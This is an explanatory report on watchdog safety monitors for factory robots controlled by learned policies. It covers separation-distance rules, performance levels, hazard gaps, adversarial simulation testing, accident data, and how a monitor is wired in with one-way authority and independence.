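# Watchdog safety monitors for learning-based robots

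## Learning-based robots, their safety rules and the added monitor

A watchdog safety monitor is an additional component on a robot that detects dangerous situations the robot's ordinary safety equipment has not recognised, and slows or stops the robot. Such monitors matter most where a trained model chooses the robot's movements, because nobody can then list in advance everything the robot might do. The simplest case is a factory arm that has to halt when a person comes near. The protection a monitor adds to such an arm depends on how the arm chooses its movements and on what already protects people nearby.

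### From camera images to motion

Most industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of positions and actions that an engineer "teaches" them, such as moving to a part, closing the gripper and moving to another position. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, write that these robots largely replay recorded motions with little feedback from sensors. The robots therefore handle varying parts poorly, but a safety engineer can read the whole program and know every position the arm is meant to reach.

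A *learned policy* is a trained model that chooses the robot's actions from its sensor data. The largest current ones are vision-language-action models, which developers build by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

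At time $t$, the model takes in the camera images $I_t$, a language instruction $\ell_t$ and the robot's own state $q_t$, such as its joint angles. It outputs a "chunk" $A_t$ of the next $H$ actions. The arm carries these out in order, and the cycle repeats with new images. According to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), a chunk usually holds 10 to 50 actions, and one well-known model, π0, runs once every 500 milliseconds. In that time, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s covers half a metre based on images taken before the movement began.

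The mapping from images to actions comes out of examples. For the job of pushing a soft cable into a hole on an electric motor, Kim and colleagues recorded 185 demonstrations, less than 20 minutes of data, and trained a network to reproduce the motions from the pictures. No one wrote a rule for a cable that bends to the left. On a live production line the system then completed 322 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations in a little over five hours, so the method can clearly work. (The same team kept hand-taught motions and an ordinary scheduler for the parts of the job that never vary.)

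The method does not produce a program that anyone can read. Most recent vision-language-action models have 3 to 7 billion numerical parameters, which together determine the robot's behaviour. Testing cannot cover every situation either, because a camera can deliver more different images than anyone could try, and good behaviour on one image is weak evidence about similar ones. Kadam and Parsa report that two models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks fell to 0% once the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model did better, but its success rate on one group of tasks was still only 38%. In a second test series, changing the camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%. These tests were simulated and counted failed tasks, which are not necessarily dangerous. They do show, though, that a good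 test record is little evidence of how a model will perform when the scene differs by a few centimetres.

Safety engineering has traditionally relied on predicting hazards in advance. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) pointed out that the guidance then being prepared for collaborative robots assumed that engineers could predict and counter every hazardous condition before a robot entered service. They thought this assumption did not suit robots that learn new tasks on the job, and proposed doing part of the safety checking while the robot operates. Their objection applies less to a policy that stops learning before it reaches the factory, because engineers can test the final version, although they cannot test it on every image it will receive.

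### Safety functions and the protective stop

Factories therefore rely on separate safety functions, rather than the learned policy, to keep people safe. These functions are simple enough to analyse completely. A *deterministic safety function* applies a fixed rule, so the same input always produces the same response. *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), divides such a function into a sensor, logic that processes the sensor's signal, and an actuator that switches something. For example, a laser scanner sweeps an area beside the robot, a safety controller checks whether anything is inside a set boundary, and a switching device halts the drives if so. The response doesn't depend on why the arm is moving, so the same scanner can guard a taught program or a learned policy. Together, these safety functions make up the robot's *primary safety system*.

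The rules are short. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, gives this example: if a person is closer than 1.0 m, limit speed to 30%. It contrasts such rules with constraints like not handing someone a tool blade-first, which depend on the meaning of a scene and can't be captured by a single measurement.

Even a simple safety rule takes time to take effect. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) describes a typical cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening). The cell's designers had to allow for both the sensor delay and the time the arm needs to stop, which is usually longer. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) give a response time of 11 milliseconds for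 their light curtain and a stopping time of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for their walking humanoid robot.

The safety function triggers a *protective stop*, a commanded halt that brings the robot to a defined safe state and allows an orderly restart. Unlike an emergency stop, it does not depend on a person pressing a button. In an ABB controller manual, ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the protective inputs connect to presence-sensing devices, so the stop needs no human decision. Restarting the robot often does need one. In the Siemens cell that Ding and colleagues built, the logic stays latched until an operator has cleared the area and acknowledged the event.

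How the robot halts is a separate matter, for which the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets them out as follows:

- Category 0 removes power from the drives immediately, with no control over the motion that remains.
- Category 1 brings the robot to rest under control and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the robot to rest under control and leaves the power on, so that the arm holds its position.

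Manufacturers assign the stop categories differently. Universal Robots uses category 2 for the protective stop, category 1 for the emergency stop and category 0 for faults and exceeded limits. In the ABB manual, the protective inputs start a category 0 or 1 stop. Any of the three categories can bring an arm bolted to the floor to a safe state, but a walking humanoid falls over if its power is cut, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

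### What a performance level promises

A safety device can itself break, as when a scanner's receiver dies. Engineers therefore grade a safety function by how rarely it suffers a *dangerous failure*, a fault that leaves it unable to act when needed. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 uses five *performance levels* (PL), from a to e, and a parallel family of standards uses *safety integrity levels* (SIL). The two scales cover corresponding ranges, so engineers write them together, as in "PL e / SIL 3". The failure rates below are from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*. The last column converts the highest rate allowed into an average time between dangerous failures for equipment that runs continuously.

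| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL | Average time between failures, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | about 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | about 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | about 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | about 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | about 1,140 years |

According to DGUV, the level a machine needs depends on whether the injury would be permanent, whether the operator is in the danger zone often or for long, and whether the operator could still get out of the way. The designer then adds up the failure rates along the chain. In a Siemens emergency-stop circuit that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, detection contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the logic 5.0 and the switching of power about 1.5. The total, a little over 7 per billion hours, is below the limit for level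 e.

Such a number measures how often the equipment fails to do what its designers specified, not whether they specified the right thing. According to DGUV, the safety parts of a control system reduce risk only if someone defined the safety function correctly at the outset. DGUV notes in its later guide that the 2023 edition of the standard puts special emphasis on this. Because only departures from the specification count as failures, a scanner can meet its required level for its whole working life and still report a clear floor while a person stands in danger where its beam does not reach.

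### The watchdog monitor

A *watchdog monitor* is a secondary component that detects critical situations the primary safety system did not recognise and triggers a protective response. A *critical situation* here means a state that will lead to harm unless something intervenes in time. A watchdog monitor can use any technology that performs this task, such as a camera with a neural network or a second depth sensor with a simple threshold.

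The idea of a safety monitor is older than learned policies. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, trace it to a 1986 text that described safety monitors as an additional control device for actions such as emergency stops and speed limits. Ding and colleagues used a similar device in the Siemens humanoid cell, where the robot has its own laser-based obstacle stop to complement the light curtain, not replace it. They deliberately left this stop out of the safety calculation because no one had established how reliable or independent it was. Even a monitor of unknown reliability does not reduce the existing protection, provided that it can only add stops and never cancel one. That depends on the wiring, which is discussed later. Such a monitor may well reduce production time through *false stops*, which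 are halts when no critical situation existed.

The words "watchdog" and "monitor" both have other uses, and the differences matter.

A *watchdog timer* checks that a computer or a connection is still working. If the expected signal does not arrive within a set time, the timer forces a restart or a halt. The Siemens cell has one on its wireless link. When the team broke the connection in four ways, three times each, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Because this kind of timer reacts only to a missing signal, it does not stop a robot that is about to hit a person while the link is working.

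A rule-based checker may also be the main protection. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) considers two safeguards for a robot with propellers. One is a ring of whiskers that trip small switches and cut the power on contact. The other is a rule-based reasoning program with a collision sensor, which can steer the robot away. The second is much more sophisticated, but the safety case relies on each as its main protection, so neither is a watchdog monitor in the sense used here.

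An AI detector that takes over the scanner's job is the hardest case to distinguish from a watchdog monitor. Kim and colleagues ran their motor line without fences and relied on a neural network that reads three-dimensional laser data. The arm stops if objects fill more than 0.1% of a stop zone around the workspace, and slows to 70% of its normal speed if they appear only in a wider slow-down zone. The team call this a "safety monitor" and describe it as a research prototype without certification. It does what a scanner does in a conventional cell, so it is the primary safeguard. A primary detector has to catch everyone who approaches, while a watchdog monitor handles only the cases the scanner missed, which are fewer and probably more unusual. A good score in the first role therefore does not show that a detector would do well in the second.

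Some surveys define safety monitors differently. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) uses "safety monitor" for mechanisms that guard against errors in a trained perception model, because safety-critical decisions should not rely blindly on the model's outputs. This report counts such a mechanism as a watchdog monitor if it can stop the robot in situations that the primary safety system has allowed.

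### The example cell

All the calculations that follow use the same invented robot cell. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the walking speed. Ding and colleagues note that ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safety equipment, prescribes that speed.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed of the robot arm | 1.0 m/s |
| Speed of an approaching person | 1.6 m/s |
| Reaction time of the scanner | 0.1 s |
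| Time for the arm to stop, once commanded | 0.4 s |
| Distance the arm travels while stopping | 0.2 m |
| Allowance for a person's reach past the scanner's boundary | 0.85 m |
| Uncertainty in measured positions | 0.1 m |
| Camera monitor | 20 frames per second, 0.3 s reaction |

A learned policy moves the arm between a bin and a work surface. A laser scanner close to the floor sweeps a horizontal plane and triggers a protective stop when anything enters its zone. A formula that combines the first seven values gives the required size of the zone. A camera above the cell sends images to the watchdog monitor.

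Suppose a low parts rack closes off one side, and the designers assumed that nobody would reach across it. A worker drops a component, stands behind the rack and leans over to pick it up. The worker's legs stay outside the scanner's zone and their head and arms pass above its plane, so the scanner correctly reports a clear zone. The policy is partway through a chunk of actions, and the arm keeps moving its gripper towards the worker's hand, 0.8 m away.

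When the worker comes into the camera's view, the monitor takes 0.3 s to command a protective stop, and the arm moves 0.3 m in that time. The arm then takes another 0.4 s and 0.2 m to come to rest. In total it moves 0.5 m in 0.7 s, and it stops 0.3 m short of the hand if the hand has not moved. The scanner reacts faster and would have stopped the arm in 0.3 m, but its plane was too low.

In some cases, those extra 0.2 m determine whether the robot stops in time. If the hand had been only 0.4 m away, the monitor would still have detected the danger and issued the same command, but the gripper would have struck the hand at about 0.7 m/s while braking. An alarm that comes too late to prevent harm counts as a *missed detection*, as if the monitor had raised no alarm.

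## What fixed safety rules fail to recognise

The scanner in the example cell missed the worker behind the rack even though every part of it was working. Its designers had used an established rule to size the zone, but that rule depends on several assumptions, each of which can be false.

### The separation-distance rule

In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot has to slow down or stop before a person comes closer than a calculated distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots:

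$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_p$ is the required distance between person and robot. For the example cell, the terms come to the following values.

| Term | Meaning | Example cell |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
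| $S_s$ | Distance the robot moves while braking | 0.20 m |
| $C$ | Distance a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.85 m |
| $Z_d + Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.10 m |
| $S_p$ | Required distance | 2.05 m |

The sum is for a bad case, in which the person walks straight at the arm with a hand stretched out while the arm moves straight at the person. Most of the 2.05 m comes from the person's walking and reaching, and only 0.3 m from the robot's movement.

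Designers can fix the distance once from worst-case values, as in the example cell, or let the controller recalculate it from the current speeds. If the arm slowed to 0.5 m/s and braked at the same rate, it would stop in 0.2 s and 0.05 m, and the required distance would fall to 1.53 m. A sensor that reacts more slowly than the scanner, such as the camera monitor, needs a longer distance.

The formula now has more formal weight than it had in 2016. In the second part of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), which covers robot cells, clause 5.14.5 deals with speed and separation monitoring and Annex L with the distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the formulas had moved into this annex from clause 5.5.4 of the technical specification. The annex is normative,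 so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

### Where the rule falls short

The calculated distance protects people only if the sensor detects them when they cross it, the danger comes from being close to the arm, the values in the formula are right, and the arm stays where the designers expected.

A laser scanner detects only what its beam hits. The worker in the example leaned over the beam, but a pillar can also hide a person. A pillar inside the zone would trigger constant stops, so designers shape the zone around it, and the beam cannot reach anyone standing directly behind the pillar. Suppose a person steps out from behind the pillar 0.7 m from the arm and walks towards it as the arm moves towards them. They collide a little under 0.3 s later, with the arm still moving at more than 0.5 m/s, even though the scanner reacted within its specified 0.1 s. A camera above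 the cell can see behind the pillar, so a monitor could command the stop before the person steps out.

In other cases, the sensor detects the person but the rule does not cover what will hurt them. Gleirscher and colleagues note that the tool or the load often poses a greater threat than the robot itself. The hazards they list, from the same 1986 text that described early safety monitors, include workpieces that the robot releases unexpectedly, welding sparks and flying tools. The introduction to the ISO standard makes a similar point by contrasting a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The formula contains no term for this difference. (It makes no distinction on the other side either. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that existing sensors treat an approaching automated vehicle like a person, so the robot slows or stops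 for a machine.)

A protective stop removes the danger from a robot arm's movement but can leave the danger from its load. For example, a gripper picks up a sharp-edged casting by one corner. A worker enters the zone to clear a jam, and the scanner stops the arm as specified. The casting then slips and falls on the worker's hand. A second stop command would be useless because the arm is already still. A monitor can help only if it detects the bad grip before the arm lifts the casting high enough to injure someone.

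The rule can also fail when one of its values is no longer correct. Suppose two castings stick together and the policy lifts both. The robot arm now needs 0.6 s and 0.3 m to stop instead of 0.4 s and 0.2 m. The person's travel rises to 1.12 m and the required distance to 2.47 m, but the zone still ends at 2.05 m. A worker who walks in with their arms at their sides is still safe because the reach allowance covers the 0.42 m shortfall, so this kind of error can go unnoticed for months. But a worker who walks in with a hand stretched out may touch the moving robot arm.

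Some robots' stopping times are hard to specify. For the walking humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested, the stopping time depends on the robot's balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. They could only base the separation distance on the longest stopping time they measured, and they do not call that distance certified.

Other values are a matter of judgement. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 m/s for the person's speed, half the usual value, because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values, the required distance is about 0.35 m, compared with about 0.53 m at 1.6 m/s. The lower speed may well be reasonable for people working at a table, but the protection then depends on nobody moving faster.

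The 2025 standard includes some defence against wrong values. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it requires engineers to verify the configuration of safety functions and protect it with checksums, which are short numbers computed from the settings. If someone changes the stopping-time setting from 0.4 s to 0.3 s, the checksum changes too, which reveals the alteration. With the two castings, the setting is still the 0.4 s that the engineer entered, so the checksum matches.

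The last assumption is that the arm follows a fixed path, so that the designers can measure the distance from its outermost point, but a learned policy has no such path. In the example cell, the policy might drop a part near the rack and, given the next images, output a chunk of actions that reaches for the part in a place where the designers never expected the gripper to go.

Engineers can close much of this gap without understanding the policy. They can set limits on the arm's position and speed that hold whatever the policy outputs, and measure the scanner's zone from the edge of the space those limits allow. Ding and colleagues similarly restricted their robot's route and commanded speed, because a walking robot can approach the light curtain from the inside. Such limits make the zone larger and cause more stops. They also do not restrict what the arm does inside the permitted space,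 where it can still push a bin off the table or pin a hand against the rack.

Companies cannot close the remaining gaps with a complete list of hazards because, according to the ISO standard, robot cells vary too much for such a list to be possible. They therefore have to assess each cell themselves, and Gleirscher and colleagues warn that the results are only as good as the analyst.

### Faults and insufficient specifications

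A scanner can miss a person because of a *component fault* or an *insufficient specification*. A failed receiver is a component fault, because the scanner no longer does what its designers specified. If the beam passes below the worker's chest, the scanner does exactly what they specified, but the specification was not good enough for the situation. Gleirscher and colleagues describe this second possibility for collaborative robots in general, noting that a system can be unsafe even when no function fails and it meets its requirements.

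For road vehicles, ISO 21448 addresses insufficient specification under the name "safety of the intended functionality". An example is a driver-assistance camera that has no fault but does not recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers component faults in cars.

The remedies for a fault do little against an insufficient specification. The performance level reflects how often a receiver fails, but a beam that is too low has no such rate. The scanner misses every worker who leans over the rack and none who walks in upright, so how often it misses someone depends on how people behave around the cell. A self-test finds a dead receiver within a fraction of a second, but a scanner mounted at the wrong height passes every self-test. A second scanner protects against the failure of the first, but at the same height it would miss the same worker.

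The line between a fault and an insufficient specification is not always sharp. A corrupted memory cell that changes the stopping time is a fault, while a stopping time that was correct for one casting but is wrong for two is an insufficient specification, even though the arm moves identically in both cases. A watchdog monitor may catch either, but it is particularly useful for catching insufficient specifications. The monitor's own specification may also be insufficient, and a cause such as glare can affect the scanner and camera together.

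### A simulated person who looks for gaps

Engineers can search for insufficient specifications before a robot cell enters service by using a simulated person. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put a virtual worker into simulations of six robot workplaces and rewarded it for getting into danger. They looked only for hazards in the design, configuration or programming, and left out random component failures, for which engineers have established methods.

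The virtual worker chose one of six walking movements and one of six postures every 0.2 s, giving 36 possible actions. It walked at 1.6 m/s. There were about 2.8 trillion possible sequences of eight actions, far too many to try. To keep that number from growing, the team did not simulate arm movements as separate actions. Instead, whenever the robot was near, the program calculated whether the worker's arm could reach it, including around or behind a barrier.

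A sequence counted as unsafe if the worker touched the robot while it was moving fast enough to exceed the ISO/TS 15066 force limit for the part of the body it touched. The search used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences and returns more often to opening moves that have scored well. It rewarded unsafe contacts and penalised harmless sequences, but the penalty was smaller if the situation at the end was more dangerous, so near misses guided the search as well as collisions. The penalty was 100 points for ending more than 1.5 m from the robot, but only about 1.1 for ending half a metre from an arm that could strike with one and a half times the permitted force.

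People who had not worked on the method built the six workplaces and planted one flaw in each. The team ran the adversarial search ten times per workplace, with up to 320 sequences per run, and compared it with a worker that acted at random. The table's middle column sorts the flaws by the assumptions discussed above. Each pair of numbers gives the result for the adversarial search first and the random worker second.

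| Planted flaw | What went wrong | Average sequences needed | Runs that missed it, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening in a barrier is too close to the robot's path | Wrong distance | 16.3 / 37.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Sensor mat covers the front of the cell, so a worker can walk round it and reach behind the fence | Person not detected | 131.6 / 203.4 | 1 / 4 |
| Scanner slows the robot enough to protect arms and body, but not the head | Danger not covered | 83.1 / 115.8 | 0 / 1 |
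| Arm sticks out at one point of its path, within reach of someone coming through the light curtain | Arm position not allowed for | 14.9 / 28.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Worker enters one robot's scanner zone and reaches for the neighbouring robot, which keeps running | Danger not covered | 69.4 / 174.3 | 0 / 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of a heavy workpiece | Wrong value | 24.6 / 71.1 | 0 / 0 |

In all six workplaces, someone could get hurt while every device worked as specified. In the workplace with two robots, for example, the scanner detected the worker at once but stopped the wrong machine.

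The adversarial search found the planted flaw in 59 of 60 runs. In the other run, the virtual worker settled on a high-scoring collision that stayed below the force limit and never found the worse one. Random movement also found the flaw in 53 of 60 runs, so most of these flaws were not hard to find. For the head collision, the averages of 83 and 116 sequences have standard deviations of 46 and 113, so with ten runs each, the difference could be chance.

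The virtual worker could walk and bend, but it could not drop a part, trip or climb. The force calculation ignored the robot's direction, so a robot moving away from the worker could still count as dangerous. A human had to replay each finding to judge whether it was realistic. Huck and colleagues stress that such a search can reveal hazards but cannot show that a cell is safe. Because they worked with planted flaws, their results also do not show how common such flaws are in real factories.

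None of the six robots ran a learned policy. The team assumed that the robot system always responds the same way to a given human action. They expect the method to suit neural networks in future, since it needs no knowledge of the system's inner workings. For the example cell, however, the search would have to vary the position of the parts and the lighting as well as the worker's movements, because all of these can change what the policy does. The number of possibilities, already enormous, would become much larger.

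### What accident records show

The share of robot injuries that happened while the safeguards worked as designed should show how much these gaps matter, because a watchdog monitor might have helped in those cases. Several studies have counted robot accidents, but they sorted them in other ways.

*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set, with 1,076 claims. Reviewers used descriptions of one to three sentences to record whether the robot was mobile, stood in a cage and had power, and whether the work was collaborative. Their scheme had no category for whether a scanner or light curtain had worked. About 58% of the claims involved contact with objects or equipment. Another 21% involved overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts, which no protective stop can prevent.

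*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examines 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019, attributing 237 to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions. In 148 of the behaviour cases, the worker had gone to a dangerous place or part. A worker can reach a dangerous place because a fence is missing, because someone has switched off a scanner, or because the scanner does not cover that spot, so these figures do not show that the safeguards worked and the worker was at fault. Lee and colleagues mention missing safety devices among the possible reasons for unsafe behaviour.

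In their data, only 46% of the accidents happened during operation, typically while someone was doing an irregular job such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. Another 43% happened during maintenance, and the rest during installation or preparation. Deaths follow a similar pattern. Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges* summarises an analysis of 41 deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2017, in which 78% of the cases involved a robot striking a worker, often during maintenance. A monitor that technicians switch off with the other safeguards before maintenance would not prevent deaths during that work.

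*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers 77 accidents from severe injury reports from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which mostly resulted in finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The study recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs, which a scanner near the floor does not do. This is the strongest hint in the accident data that existing sensors miss people in the way the example describes, but the study does not count how many of the 77 workplaces had a working sensor.

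None of these sources reports how often robots injured people while all the safeguards worked as designed, so accident records cannot yet show how many injuries a watchdog monitor would prevent. Investigators would have to record which safeguards the cell had, whether they were switched on, what they detected and how far away the person was when the robot began to stop. A three-sentence description is rarely long enough to include all this, so the OSHA study recommends more structured and detailed reports.

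## How the monitor is connected to the robot

Accident records do not show which dangers the existing safeguards do not cover, so engineers have to work out what a monitor must do from the hazards of the particular robot cell. They then have to connect the monitor so that its alarm reaches the motors in time and a fault in the monitor cannot weaken the protection people already have.

### From a hazard to a requirement

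*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes how engineers turn a hazard into a condition that a monitor can check. They state a safety objective in ordinary language, such as "the robot platform must not collide with a human", then translate it into measurable quantities. For a mobile robot with a laser sensor, the condition compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle.

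The distance at which the monitor stops the robot has to be based on the robot's own braking distance. *Safe-ROS* (2025) gives a simulated robot a separate safety program whose only rule is to stop the robot immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm. That is enough only for a robot that can stop in less than 5 cm, and the arm in the example cell needs 20 cm for braking alone.

For a watchdog monitor, engineers also have to subtract what the primary safety system already covers. The table shows this subtraction for three hazards in the example cell.

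| Hazard | What the scanner covers | What remains | What the monitor must detect | By when | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes a person | People whose legs enter the zone | A worker leaning over the rack | A hand or head above the rack | Hand still 1.72 m from the arm | Protective stop |
| Casting falls on a hand | Movement of the arm | The load slipping out of the gripper | A bad grip | Casting less than 0.1 m above the table, after braking | Stop, then lower the casting |
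| Arm brakes too slowly with two castings | People who enter while the arm carries one casting | The longer stopping distance | A load above the specified weight | Before the arm exceeds 0.7 m/s | Limit speed to 0.7 m/s |

The 1.72 m applies to a hand moving towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. The monitor and the arm together need 0.7 s, in which the hand covers 1.12 m and the arm 0.5 m, and the uncertainty in position adds 0.1 m. No reach allowance is needed because the camera has to locate the hand itself. If the hand stays still, 0.6 m is enough.

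The 0.1 m limit for the casting is an assumed height above which a fall could injure someone. At 1.0 m/s, the arm would lift the casting 0.3 m before the monitor reacted, so the monitor alone cannot enforce this limit. The engineers would also have to restrict the start of each lift to 0.25 m/s, so that the casting rises only about 0.09 m while the monitor reacts and the arm brakes. For the two castings, limiting the speed to 0.7 m/s reduces the required separation distance from 2.47 m to 2.00 m, just inside the existing zone. The monitor for this hazard doesn't need a camera, since it can infer the weight from the load on the motors.

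The translation becomes harder when the monitor has to interpret images. The same survey uses a car's emergency braking as an example. A laser measures distance but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and stopping for every object would make the car nearly unusable. Raw camera pixels contain no direct measure of an impending collision. Engineers therefore have to write the requirement in terms of a trained detector's output, such as "hand detected above the rack", and the monitor inherits all of that detector's errors. They can reduce the problem by working out when an error would matter. In the example cell, a missed hand is harmless while the arm is at the far side of the bin.

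### Ways to connect the monitor

The simplest connection is a *parallel stop line*. The scanner and the monitor each have a switch in the circuit that lets the arm move. Opening either switch halts the arm, even if the other stays closed.

Restarting the robot needs as much care as stopping it. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Level Human-Robot Interaction in Industrial Tasks*, built three separate safety modules for a collaborative arm, two of which pause it. One uses a camera at 30 images per second. It pauses the arm when a person's body enters the arm's range of motion and lets it continue once the person is outside. The other pauses the arm when the torque readings in a joint fluctuate strongly over 0.2 s, which suggests a collision, and lets it continue only after all the readings have stayed steady for more than five seconds. The team left integrating the modules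 to future work. If someone connected the camera and torque modules to the same "resume" command, the camera module could restart the arm a second after a collision because the person had pulled their hand away. If each module instead controlled its own switch, with the two switches wired in series, the arm would stay still until both had closed.

Engineers can also place a monitor in the path of the robot's software messages. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which programs for sensing, planning and movement exchange messages. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes monitors that may withhold a message if it violates a required property. However, withholding a message does not necessarily stop the robot immediately. If the monitor blocks a policy's next chunk of actions when the arm has 0.3 s of the previous chunk left, the arm keeps moving for those 0.3 s.

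The *Simplex architecture* gives the robot a second controller to fall back on. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace it to a 1994 proposal for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe normally drives the machine. A monitor checks the system's state and switches to a simple backup controller when that state becomes dangerous. It has to switch while the backup can still recover the situation. For the factory arm, the backup may only perform a protective stop, which makes Simplex almost the same as a stop line. Simplex is more useful on a machine that has to keep moving to stay safe.

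The backup controller also limits how well the combined system can perform. In a Berkeley student project, *Runtime Monitoring on Real-World Embedded Systems in Simulator-Free Environments*, Chang, Joshi and Cai simulated a small robot driving to a target between randomly placed obstacles, with 1,000 runs for each set-up. The learned controller alone avoided the obstacles in 19.9% of runs, the backup alone in 95.0%, and the combination in 95.3%. The last two results are too close to tell apart. On average, the robot needed 301 time steps with the learned controller, 440 with the backup and 425 with both. The monitor selected the backup most of the time, and the combination kept only about a tenth of the learned controller's speed advantage.

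In a *doer/checker pair*, the doer proposes an action, and a simpler checker approves or rejects it before the robot carries it out. A rejection leaves the robot without an action, so the engineers also have to specify a default, usually a stop. In the example cell, a checker could use geometry alone to calculate whether every position in a chunk lies within the permitted space, without understanding the policy. But it would have to recheck the chunk's distance from people with every camera image, because a person can walk 0.8 m in the half-second before the next chunk.

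In these designs, a simple component usually supervises a complicated one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* calls simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes high reliability possible. The example cell reverses this arrangement by using a learned watchdog monitor to supervise a rule-based safety function. The monitor is a neural network that checks for dangers that the scanner's fixed rule misses. It can do this because a worker leaning over a rack is easier to show in examples than to describe in a rule. But the network is less reliable than the scanner, so engineers cannot give it the final decision that the monitor has in Simplex, and neither device can be allowed to override a stop from the other.

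### One-way authority

A monitor has *one-way authority* if it can add a stop but never cancel one. The table compares such a monitor with one that can do both.

| Scanner | Monitor | Arm, if the monitor can only add stops | Arm, if the monitor can also cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Runs | Runs |
| Clear | Alarm | Stops | Stops |
| Stop | Alarm | Stops | Stops |
| Stop | Clear | Stops | **Runs** |

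A monitor of unknown reliability is acceptable only if it can trigger a stop but not cancel one. If it can cancel stops, a single monitor error can remove protection that the scanner was correctly providing.

Suppose people enter the scanner's zone four times an hour, and the monitor mistakes one in a thousand of them for an automated vehicle and cancels the stop. That makes one wrongly cancelled stop every 250 hours. Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. (The comparison is loose, because performance levels count equipment faults and not misread images, but a factor of 4,000 leaves plenty of room.)

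A monitor can cancel stops indirectly, by raising the speed limit when the floor looks empty or by shrinking the scanner's zone. Either change prevents stops that the original rule would have triggered. Designers can do the same by choosing a smaller zone from the outset because they expect the camera to detect anything outside it.

The extra authority would be useful because a robot that stops for every passing vehicle loses production time, which is why Himmelsbach and colleagues developed their method for telling people from machines. In speed and separation monitoring, the safety controller also shortens the required distance when the arm slows. This is acceptable because the controller has to meet the performance level of the whole function. A camera monitor that met the same level could have the same authority, but it would then be part of the primary safety system, and the cell would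 no longer have a separate watchdog.

### Independence

One-way authority keeps the monitor from weakening the existing protection. To add protection, the monitor must also work in situations where the scanner does not. It cannot do so in a *common-cause failure*, where one cause disables both. The cause can lie in the sensors, the computer, the software or the training data.

A monitor that analysed the scanner's measurements would have no more information about the worker behind the rack than the scanner has. The camera above the cell has different blind spots from the scanner, but both rely on light, so thick dust could block both at once. Dust would not affect a monitor that measures the load on the motors.

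If the monitor runs on the same computer as the policy, it freezes when that computer freezes. A separate computer with its own power supply avoids this. The monitor's switch in the stop line should open when the monitor loses power, so that the failure causes a false stop instead of leaving the robot running unmonitored.

Software shared by the policy and the monitor is easier to overlook. Suppose both use the same camera program, and a bug makes it keep delivering an old image of an empty table. The policy then keeps moving the arm and the monitor raises no alarm, even if the table is no longer empty.

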